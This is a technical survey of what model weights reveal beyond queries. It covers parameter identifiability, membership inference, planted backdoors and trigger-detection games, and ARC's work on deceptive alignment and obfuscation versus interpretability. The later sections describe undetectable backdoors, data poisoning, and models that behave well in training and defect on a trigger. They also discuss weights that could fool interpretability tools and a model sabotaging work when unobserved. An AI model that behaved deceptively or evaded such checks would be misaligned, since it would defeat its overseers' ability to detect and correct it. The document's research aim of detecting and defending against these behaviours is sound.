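*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) covers architectures whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. The broadest result so far is in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), which proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. A network with weights in this set stays identifiable after any small enough change to them. The function can therefore fix as many independent quantities as the network has parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron. For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output has 661 parameters and 40 hidden neurons, so its function can fix 621 quantities.

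The "most" in their title refers to architectures. An open set of weights has some volume, but it could be a tiny part of all possible weights, and Rolnick and Körding showed that networks whose weights can vary in further ways without changing the function also take up some volume. For example, suppose a neuron in the second layer has two incoming weights of −1 and a bias of −1. The ReLU outputs it receives are never negative, so its sum is at most −1 and it outputs 0 on every input. Small changes to its weights don't affect the function, so no query can reveal them.

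Deleting such useless neurons doesn't always remove the extra freedom. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks that no smaller version of the same architecture can replace, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing any output. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) reports that the amount of freedom differs from one setting of the weights to another. *Flat oceans* (2026) lists complete descriptions of this freedom only for tanh-type networks, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and typical ReLU networks of one three-layer bottleneck design.

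These theorems all assume that the tester can enter any real numbers, at least within some region. A language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so users can't test the inputs in between and the theorems don't directly apply to a chatbot.

### How the choice of inputs changes the number of queries

Even if the function determines the weights, finding them may take too many queries. The single neuron that checks a 40-bit password has a positive weight for each 1 in the password and a negative weight for each 0. If its inputs must be bits, a tester may need 2⁴⁰ queries. If its inputs can be any numbers, the tester can enter 100 in one position and 0 in the others. The output is positive if the password has a 1 in that position and 0 if it doesn't, so 40 queries reveal the password.

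Being able to enter any number doesn't always help this much. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ),

which is zero everywhere except for a triangular bump between a and a + δ. If δ is one billionth and a could be anywhere between 0 and 1, a tester needs about a billion queries to be sure of hitting the bump. An inspector can read its position from the biases.

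Chen, Klivans and Meka nevertheless proved that an efficient tester can approximately learn every ReLU network with one hidden layer. Their algorithm may miss this bump because it is only half a billionth high. An owner could make it 1 high, but only with weights of about two billion. The theorem allows the number of queries to grow with the size of the weights, so an efficient tester can still need billions of queries.

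Random examples are much less useful than chosen queries. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) proves this even for a single ReLU neuron that takes d numbers as input and is active on only a fraction p of possible inputs. A learner that must pick from a pool of random inputs needs roughly d/p outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, because most of the outputs are zero. With d = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000, that is around a million outputs. A learner that can construct its own inputs needs fewer.

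### Networks that queries can recover

Daniely and Granot (2021) proved in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* that recovering almost any ReLU network with one hidden layer takes about as many queries as the network has weights, apart from a logarithmic term. They also proved that polynomially many queries are enough for many networks with two hidden layers.

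More recent results cover a simplified transformer with one attention head. Each token is a list of d numbers. A d-by-d matrix W determines how much the last token attends to each of the others, and a vector v determines what each token contributes to the output. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that d² + d queries, as many as there are unknowns, recover both W and v exactly. For d = 1,000, that is 1,001,000 queries. If W has low rank r, a number of queries proportional to r times d is enough.

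With several heads, the outputs may not determine the weights. If two heads have the same W, they have the same attention pattern on every input, and the output depends only on the sum of their v vectors. For example, entries of 3 and 5 in the two vectors give the same output as 4 and 4. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover everything else with exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, where H is the number of heads after merging. Eight heads with d = 64 take 131,057 queries, about four for each of the 33,280 unknowns.

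Results for deeper networks need stronger conditions. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of any fixed depth in which each neuron raises its input to an even power, such as the fourth, and all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. For L layers, the number of queries grows roughly as d raised to the power of L² plus a term proportional to L. Treating a four-layer network of fourth powers as an arbitrary polynomial would give an exponent of 64, so an exponent near 16 is a large improvement. However, an exponent of 16 still means 10⁴⁸ queries when d = 1,000.

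| Network | Queries | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer, approximately | Polynomial | Limits on the size of the weights | Chen, Klivans and Meka |
| One hidden ReLU layer, exactly | Roughly proportional to the number of weights | Weights in general position | Daniely and Granot |
| Two hidden ReLU layers, exactly | Polynomial | General position; first hidden layer no wider than the input; second layer sensitive to every change in the first | Daniely and Granot |
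| One attention head | d² + d | v is not zero | Bhattamishra and colleagues |
| H attention heads | 4Hd² − 2H + 1 | Exact outputs and arithmetic | Kim and Kim |
| L layers of even powers | About d^(L²) or more | Nonnegative later weights; layers that get narrower | Tang and colleagues |

Frontier models are far from meeting these conditions. They stack many layers of attention and other components, but Kim and Kim extend their method only to a transformer with one layer and no biases. The method also assumes that a tester can enter arbitrary real-valued tokens and receive exact outputs. If the outputs are slightly off, the error in the recovered weights is at most a constant times as large, but that constant depends on the model and has no general upper limit. With 100 heads and d = 10,000, their formula gives 40 billion queries for a single layer.

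In a 2024 result cited by Kim and Kim, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the width and one matrix, the embedding projection, of production language models. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe this as limited information, but obtained in a harder and more realistic setting than their own.

### Networks that queries cannot recover

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient tester can learn all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth, even approximately and even if it can query them on any real-valued inputs. The proof needs only one of two problems to be hard, decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors, so the result could survive a quantum computer that breaks Diffie–Hellman.

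Their construction starts with a pseudorandom function f on strings of bits and turns it into a network that uses only the signs of its inputs. The network computes

ReLU(f(sign(z)) − bad(z)),

where bad(z) is large if any input is so close to zero that a ReLU network can't determine its sign reliably. The trick that revealed the password in 40 queries fails here, because entering 100 has the same effect as entering 1, and entering 0 makes the output 0. Someone who can query f on bits can work out the network's answer to any real-valued query. A tester who could learn the network would therefore be able to predict f on new inputs, which is impossible for a pseudorandom function.

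An inspector doesn't have to learn such a network because the weights are already a perfect copy of it. Having a copy doesn't prove that the inspector can extract a particular secret from it, but the shallow unobfuscatable circuits of Barak and colleagues give networks where the inspector can.

Nobody knows at what depth learning from queries becomes infeasible. Networks with one hidden layer are easy to learn approximately, and the hardness proof applies from some constant depth upward. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues connect the depths in between to an old open question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be. They also proved that networks with two hidden layers are already too hard to learn from random examples alone, assuming that a variant of learning with errors is hard.

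### Whether an example was in the training data

Some facts about a network may not follow even from knowing its output on every input. One possible example, which researchers have studied in detail, is whether a particular example was in the training data. If a clinic trains a model on its patients' records, confirming that someone's record was included reveals that the person was a patient there. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the example, which is how far its prediction is from the correct answer. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on.

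Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the weights add nothing to a well-calibrated version of this test. They assumed that training, which is partly random, produces weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)),

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on training example zᵢ and T measures how random the training is. Adding an example z to the training set multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). All the other factors that depend on θ cancel when one compares training with z to training without it. The log-odds that z was in the training data therefore change by

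(τ − ℓ(θ, z))/T,

where τ is a typical loss on z for models that never trained on it. (The full formula averages over the possible remaining examples.) If T = 1, τ = 2 and the model's loss is 0.5, the log-odds rise by 1.5, which turns a 50 percent chance into about 82 percent. The weights matter only through the loss, which a tester can measure.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, rejected the assumption about training. It fits a special method that adds carefully chosen noise and gradually shrinks its steps to zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps of noticeable size based on small batches of examples. For SGD, Suri and colleagues derived a score that also depends on

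H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the example (the direction in which the weights would have to move to change that loss fastest) and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the overall loss. This product estimates how far the example pulled the weights during training. The score uses the length of this pull and how well it lines up with the pull of the other examples, and computing either requires the weights. The derivation has its own assumptions, including that training has settled near a minimum and that removing one example barely changes the loss or the curvature there.

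In the 2019 argument, a "black-box" tester gets only the loss on the example. A tester who had recovered an equivalent network through many queries could also calculate gradients and curvature. But rescaling the neurons generally changes the length of H⁻¹g, so the result could depend on the scale that training happened to produce. The tester might be able to infer that scale from the training method. In the one-neuron example, a penalty on the squares of all three parameters favors c ≈ 1.64, which minimizes (6/c)² + c² + (2c)². The theorem shows that the loss isn't enough for the best possible test, but it leaves open whether the complete function would be enough.

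Suri and colleagues tested their score on small models, training 128 for each dataset, each on a random half of the data. They compared the score with LiRA, a leading black-box test that uses the other 127 models to estimate what losses to expect. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

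| Test | Access | Shopping records | Odd or even digits | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | Black-box | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Earlier curvature score | White-box | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| LiRA | Black-box | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.578 |
| New score | White-box | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.594 |

On the shopping records, the new score found 13.7 percent of the training examples and LiRA found 4.7 percent, with each wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other examples. The difference on clothing images was within the margin of error. LiRA did better on the digits, even though Suri and colleagues had chosen that task because it was likely to fit their theory. The earlier white-box score did no better than the loss alone, so access to the weights helps only if the tester knows what to calculate from them.

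The new score also uses all the other training examples, which gives it an advantage besides access to the weights. To find out how much this contributed, Suri and colleagues gave black-box tests the same knowledge on a smaller set of shopping records. The better of these tests reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the new score. Ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra knowledge, so the lead from using the weights is fairly small. The new score is much less accurate without knowledge of the other examples, so it is more useful to an auditor who works with the developer than to an outsider who has downloaded the weights.

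Size is a further obstacle. The curvature matrix has a row and a column for each parameter, so the matrix for a billion-parameter model would have 10¹⁸ entries. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix was just as accurate on the small models, but it took a long time for each example. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) still takes the older view, calling black-box tests "nearly as effective" as white-box ones on the grounds that the best strategy depends mainly on the loss.

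### Zero, computational and informational advantages

The advantage of having the weights depends on both the network and the question. For a single attention head, the advantage is practically zero, since a tester can recover W and v with as many queries as they have entries. The advantage is computational when the function the network computes determines the answer but no feasible set of queries finds it, as with a narrow enough bump or a network built from a pseudorandom function. For any question about what a network would do on some input, the advantage is either practically zero or computational.

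An informational advantage requires two networks that compute the same function with different weights. A seller could give one customer the neuron with c = 2 and another the neuron with c = 3. Both customers would get identical outputs, but anyone who saw the weights of a leaked copy could tell whose it was. The weights of a neuron that never activates could store a longer message.

If the network is identifiable, the seller's mark is easy to remove by rescaling every hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, then sorting the neurons in each layer by their weights. All identifiable networks with the same architecture and function end up with the same weights, called a canonical form. This erases the value of c and anything else the function doesn't determine, but a password that was readable in the weights stays readable.

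Nobody has found a feasible way to recover all of a large language model's weights from queries, so access to the weights could greatly reduce the computation needed to answer questions about the model's rare behavior. No theorem shows that recovery is impossible for ordinary trained models, because the hardness proofs rely on networks built around a pseudorandom function.

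## Detecting a planted trigger with the weights in hand

A network's weights determine its behavior on every input, including any behavior that someone has secretly planted. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The model is right 90 percent of the time. But the seller has altered it to approve returns that contain a small secret change, perhaps a different way of writing the street address, and charges tax evaders for the change. A return with this change is a trigger, an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original.

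The authority could study the weights for signs of the alteration, but it might not find any. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient examination of the finished weights can reveal certain alterations. Quanta Magazine (2023) noted that this work focused on relatively simple models.

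*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) gives the defender an easier task than judging the whole model. The defender only has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger when it arrives. A tax authority that could do this would send suspicious returns to a human auditor, and might never need to know whether the seller had altered the model.

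### The game

Christiano and colleagues describe the task as a game about functions that output a single bit:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from a known class, such as all circuits up to a certain size.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and a random input may have at most a probability ε of being one where they disagree.
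4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender has the full description of the function and can run it on more random inputs, but never sees the other function. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Since guessing wins half the time, a class of functions is defendable only if a single method wins with probability close to 1 against every attacker.

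The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, an attacker could take any two functions that agree on almost all inputs and choose as the trigger an input where they disagree, and either function could then be the original or the altered one.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. With the class of 40-bit password checks, an attacker who saw the random trigger before choosing f could make the trigger the password of f and give f\* a new random password. f\* would then reject the trigger, as it rejects almost every other input, and the two checks would disagree on only two of the 2⁴⁰ inputs. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a check with a random password and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess which one it had.

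In the actual game, the attacker must choose f first. If inputs are uniformly random, the trigger is almost certainly not f's password, so f outputs 0 on the trigger and f\* must output 1. The only check that outputs 1 on the trigger is the one whose password is the trigger. The defender therefore runs the check it is given on the given input and raises the alarm if the output is 1.

### Voting with unlimited computing time

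How well a defender with unlimited time can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Password checks have a VC dimension of 1, because a check can output 0 or 1 on any one input but no check outputs 1 on two different inputs. Circuits that compute the exclusive-or of some subset of 40 bits have a VC dimension of 40. They can produce all 2⁴⁰ patterns on the 40 inputs that contain a single 1, but they can't produce all 2⁴¹ patterns on any 41 inputs because there are only 2⁴⁰ such circuits. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

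Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The defender tries to predict what the original function would answer on the given input, and reports a planted trigger if the function in hand answers differently. To make the prediction, the defender uses a method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, which takes a function's answers on m − 1 random inputs and predicts its answer on another random input with an error rate of at most d/m.

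The examples come from the function being checked, which may be the altered one. A large batch will probably include an altered answer, which could spoil the prediction, but a small batch makes the prediction less accurate. Christiano and colleagues set the batch size, m, to about 1/(5ε), so that at most one batch in five contains an altered answer. They then make a separate prediction from each of many batches and take a majority vote.

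For example, let d be 40 and ε one in a million, so each batch has 200,000 examples. The vote on a trigger can be wrong only if at least half of the predictions are wrong. In that case, either altered answers got into at least a quarter of the batches, or the prediction method failed at least a quarter of the time.

- Altered answers get into at most a fifth of the batches on average. With 2,000 batches, the chance that they get into a quarter is at most about one in 22,000, and more batches reduce it further.
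- More batches don't help with failures of the method itself, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any batch. But a random trigger has at most a 4d/m chance of being such an input, or 8 in 10,000.

With enough batches, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, which is 99.94 percent here. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, ε must be below about one in 1.5 trillion for the same formula to give at least 99 percent.

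No method can give the defender a better chance of winning than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as (d − 1)ε is at most 1. The attacker can enforce this limit by taking d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, giving d − 1 of them probability ε each, and choosing the answers at random. If the trigger is one of those d − 1 inputs, the attacker reverses the answer there. The new pattern looks just as random as the old one, so the defender can only guess. With d = 101 and ε = 1/1,000, the defender has to guess in a tenth of games and so wins at most 95 percent of them overall.

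The voting method needs only the function's outputs on random inputs, so a tester without the weights could use it equally well. Its drawback is that the prediction method takes exponential time.

### Efficient defenders

Some classes allow much faster prediction. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a program that is right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues replace the slow prediction method with such an algorithm. The defence then runs in polynomial time, provided ε is smaller than one over some polynomial. So every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, again without reading the code.

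The converse is false, since some classes of functions can be defended but not efficiently learned. One example is a class of 2ⁿ random functions of n bits. No efficient learner can work out which of these functions produced a set of examples. But any two of them almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no close match to substitute for the original, and the defender can approve every function. The proof assumes that all programs can consult a shared random function, because the functions' tables would be too large to store. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also work.

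They also give a version in which the attacker can always plant a trigger. Each function may make an exception for one input, which its description lists openly. The defender checks whether the given input is the listed one. A tester would first have to identify the underlying random function, which is infeasible, so in this example the defence depends on having the description.

### Reading a decision tree

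Christiano and colleagues call that example "somewhat contrived" and offer decision trees as a more natural one. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branching on each result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the original tree outputs the first bit of a 40-bit input, and an attacker wants to change its answer on a single trigger. The altered tree has to test all 40 bits to separate the trigger from every other input, so the trigger ends up at an unusually deep leaf.

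The defender therefore only has to count how many different bits the tree tests on the given input. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached by testing k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves reached by testing 17 or more different bits together receive less than 1 percent of inputs, so a defender who flags every input with a count of at least 17 will rarely raise a false alarm.

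An attacker can't avoid these deep leaves if ε is small enough. Each tree gives one answer throughout the leaf that contains the trigger. The two trees disagree on the trigger, so they disagree on every input that the two leaves share. If the trigger's leaf comes after 16 tests in the original tree and j tests in the altered one, the leaves share at least 2⁻⁽¹⁶⁺ʲ⁾ of all inputs. That fraction can't exceed ε, so if ε is below one in 10 billion, j must be at least 18, and the defender raises the alarm.

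This defence takes about as long as running the tree once and uses no examples. An efficient tester could also defend decision trees, because a known algorithm can learn them from chosen queries, but such algorithms generally need at least as many queries as the input has bits. Reading the code of a decision tree therefore saves computation but isn't essential.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it makes use of how the function arrives at its answer. They would like to find others, but a simple extension to logical formulas fails. A defender might raise the alarm whenever an input produces a combination of signals at some gate that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a way around this. Writing AND as multiplication, the four-bit version starts with x₃x₄ and alters it to

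((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃,

which gives a different answer only on the input 1110. In the 40-bit version, the trigger is one input in 2⁴⁰, yet every gate receives every combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs.

Multiplying out the four-bit formula gives x₁x₂x₃ OR x₃x₄. In the 40-bit version, the first term is a product of 39 bits, which almost never equals 1, so the defender would notice it at once. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to rewrite a formula before checking it. Nobody knows whether an efficient defence exists for all formulas of polynomial size.

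### Circuits that no efficient defender can check

Christiano and colleagues proved that general circuits have no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) both exist. iO hides which of two equivalent programs someone started from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a polynomial-size circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and no efficient defender, even with the complete circuit and the trigger, can do noticeably better than guessing whether the circuit was changed. The proof also uses one-way functions because the original and changed circuits disagree on the trigger and so aren't equivalent, as iO requires.

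A defender with unlimited time would still win this game by voting, because polynomial-size circuits have polynomial VC dimension and the altered circuit differs from the original on only one input in 2ⁿ. The obstacle is purely computational, and it applies to neural networks in general as well as to circuits.

This attacker writes the altered function directly, but many attackers instead add examples to a model's training data that pair triggers with bad behavior, and rely on ordinary training to create the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method gives them no cryptographic advantage if the rule that defines a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the examples. If training on 10,000 labelled examples makes a model follow the rule, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn it, and a defender with as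 many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a model that recognizes triggers equally well. An attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model won't learn it from training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all the numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. The table gives accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers.

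| Rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86 to 94 percent | 85 to 93 percent |
| Hard | 50 to 51 percent | 48 to 51 percent |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models had memorized many of their training sequences but learned nothing that carried over to new ones.

The proof assumes, however, that the defender has a supply of labelled triggers, which the weights don't come with. In another experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained every string on a secret list. Kaneko used an existing tool to search the altered model for likely strings, then ran the model on texts containing them to see which texts set off the planted response. This produced good enough examples for lists of up to eight strings, but usually not for ten.

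### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

A defender who can't detect an alteration may still be able to remove its effects. In *Oblivious Defense*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo some large number but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45 percent of the time. A majority vote over many attempts is almost certainly right, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

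Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of n numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region. To check the answer on one input, the defender draws two other points on a line through it, chosen so that each on its own is a uniformly random input. The model has to be accurate on most random inputs to be worth buying, so its answers at these points are probably good. The defender uses the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input by linear extrapolation, repeats this with new points, and takes the median of the estimates. Averaging the model's answers over nearby inputs would be less safe, because the seller could have altered them throughout the neighborhood of a trigger.

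This repair needs no new data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies errors, so with n = 100, the model's answers on most inputs must be 2,000 times more precise than the answer the defender wants. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar method for polynomials, where the errors grow much faster. For some functions of bits, including shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model that is essentially the same whatever the seller did.

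All these methods rely on knowing something about the correct answers, such as that they are nearly linear. If the correct answers have no structure, querying a suspect model is no better than collecting new data. None of these methods uses the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether access to them would make repair faster.

### Checking a model with help from its maker

The LessWrong post *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* adapts the game to a case where a person asks a powerful AI to build a fast copy of a trusted but slow system. The AI may have planted an error in the copy. The person can query the trusted system for a while, but later has to flag a randomly chosen input if the copy is wrong on it. If the copy is perfect and the AI is honest, the person must flag at most 1 percent of inputs.

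According to the post's theorem, the person can win more than 98 percent of the time, even when both systems are arbitrary circuits of a given polynomial size. Suppose, for example, that inputs are 10,000 bits long and each circuit can be described in 10⁸ bits. The person queries the trusted system on 10¹² random inputs and considers every circuit that matches all the answers. Almost certainly, every one of these circuits disagrees with the trusted system on fewer than one input in 10,000. So on at least 99 percent of inputs, at least 99 percent of these circuits give the same answer as the trusted system.

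No one could list all these circuits, but the untrusted AI has unlimited computing power in this game, so it can do the exponentially long work of counting them. It has to prove its count in an exchange that the person can check efficiently. Each new input is then put to a vote of the circuits, as before. The AI has to prove that more than 99 percent of them agree with the copy, and if it fails, the person flags the input.

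The result doesn't contradict the theorem about circuits, because the defender in that theorem has neither a trusted system to query nor a powerful helper. According to the post, the AI has to perform extremely hard computations and take part every time someone uses the copy. The proof also covers only one bad input and assumes that the AI doesn't choose that input.

### Models that behave well until they see an opportunity

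Christiano and colleagues study triggers partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to behave well while it appears to be in training and to stop cooperating when its input contains signs that it is not. The original function corresponds to a reliably cooperative model, the altered function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input containing those signs.

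ARC argues that the deceptive model would differ from the cooperative one on very few training inputs, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, ε should be small compared with 1/d, the range in which a defender with unlimited time can win.

The analogy is weakest where the game depends on a random trigger. A deceptive model would choose its opportunities by its own reasoning, so a defender couldn't assume they would be typical inputs. Voting also involves training new models on the old one's answers, and whatever made the old model deceptive could affect the new ones too.

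A mechanistic defence might carry over better. If a defender could find the part of a network that detects whether it is in training, unusual activity there would reveal the trigger regardless of how it arose. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the organization is trying to find mechanistic explanations of networks' behavior and use them to detect misalignment, but few defences of this kind exist so far.

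Developers also know more than the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, the attacker uses a secret key, and anyone with the key could easily recognize the trigger. ARC suggests that training records might likewise reveal a deceptive model when its finished weights do not, and proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation.

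## Whether obfuscation theory defeats interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its weights and internal signals. Results about obfuscation support arguments both that this is hopeless and that it is bound to reveal something.

### The argument that weights can be unreadable

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists.
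2. Anyone can write a network as a circuit, obfuscate it, and turn the result back into a network that is at most polynomially larger.
3. A general method for interpreting finished weights would have to work on the obfuscated network too.

An efficient method that recovered how the original network reached its answers could distinguish two equivalent designs. iO rules this out, so no efficient method can work for every set of weights. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this, writing in 2026 that "standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case" if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way.

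The existence of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a well-supported conjecture, and the translation between networks and circuits is proved. But the argument so far covers only *how* a network computes its function, while auditors usually want to know what the network will do. A proof that uses one-way functions partly addresses this question by showing that no efficient defender can check every circuit for a planted trigger.

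The argument also applies only to networks that someone has run through an obfuscator. It proves that unreadable networks can exist, but not that any network in use is unreadable.

### The argument that code always leaks

No compiler can turn every program into a virtual black box. Optimists infer from this theorem that code always gives something away, so an inspector with the weights must learn more than a tester.

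The theorem covers only some functions, so it does not show that inspecting a program always reveals more than testing it. Even for those functions, the inspector recovers a string and some source code that a designer put there. The theorem gives no reason to think that a model's weights would reveal what an auditor might want to know, such as whether the model would sabotage its user's work when nobody is checking.

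To guarantee disclosure, a developer could attach an unobfuscatable component to a model, much as Barak and colleagues attached one to a signing program, but a developer with something to hide would leave it out.

Both arguments rely on programs that someone builds for a purpose. Whether either applies to ordinary models depends on what training does to their weights.

### Whether training could act as an obfuscator

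Most networks get their weights from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors on training data. One side of the dispute points out that this procedure has little in common with a cryptographic obfuscator, which carries out a long, exact computation to hide a program's form. Training favors weights that lower the error, and hiding the form of a computation doesn't lower it.

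However, some proposed obfuscators are much simpler, such as the local mixing of gates that Canetti, Chamon and colleagues are exploring. Like local mixing, training makes a huge number of small, partly random changes, some of which barely affect the function. Nobody has shown that these changes obfuscate the network. Most of them are meant to change the function, and the number of weights stays fixed, which limits how much redundant computation the network can contain.

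Training could also produce misleading weights without hiding everything about them. Winer writes that gradient descent has optimized models to look good to people, and "quite possibly to fool us". The risk is greatest if developers use an interpretability tool as a training signal. ARC eventually hopes to do this by training models to reduce their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. Training would then favor any weights that get a low estimate, whether because the model is safe or because the tool misses the danger. ARC therefore wants estimators that remain accurate even when models are trained against them.

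### Recording structure as training creates it

ARC's answer to obfuscation is to watch the whole training process instead of analyzing only the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center gives this plan a mathematical form, called "train and explain", in *Competing with sampling*. A training algorithm T receives a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the random choices of training data, and produces the weights T(s). The claim is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that receives the same seed and produces an explanation E(s), with

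Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

Given the weights and the explanation, a mechanistic estimator should satisfy the matching sampling principle on average over seeds. If E took exactly as long as T, running both would take the developer twice as long as training alone.

Suppose T trains a network in the usual way and then obfuscates it, using random choices from the seed. Someone who has only the finished weights can't undo this. But E can repeat the training, keep a copy of the network from just before the obfuscation, and include that copy in the explanation. An obfuscator can hide a program only from someone who doesn't have its random choices, and E has all of them.

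The claim is that a suitable E exists for each training algorithm, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Winer suggests what an explanation might look like, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, completely describes AlphaZero's weights. This description is little help in predicting what AlphaZero will do, because running it means repeating the training. An explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

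The plan also requires access to training from the beginning. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, considers a company that only refines a base model from 2024 and no longer trains models from scratch. He believes ARC's position is that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model. An outsider who downloads published weights has the same problem unless the developer also releases the seed, data and training code.

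### The no-coincidence principle

Watching training helps only if a network's surprising behavior has an explainable cause. ARC bases its confidence on the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't turn it into a proof.

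In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed a version of the principle that mathematicians could prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n wires, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

Take n = 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and a random output does so about one time in a million. A circuit that behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs should therefore send about a million of these inputs to outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that it sends none is

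(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰),

or about one in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates each, and for n = 20 there are fewer than 10^63,000 of these. So luck alone should not give even one of them the property. Yet some circuits do have it, such as the one that flips every bit, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

Hilton uses this kind of count to decide which coincidences need a reason. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten will be true without any particular reason.

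The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- For every circuit with the property, the verifier accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, the verifier accepts no explanation.

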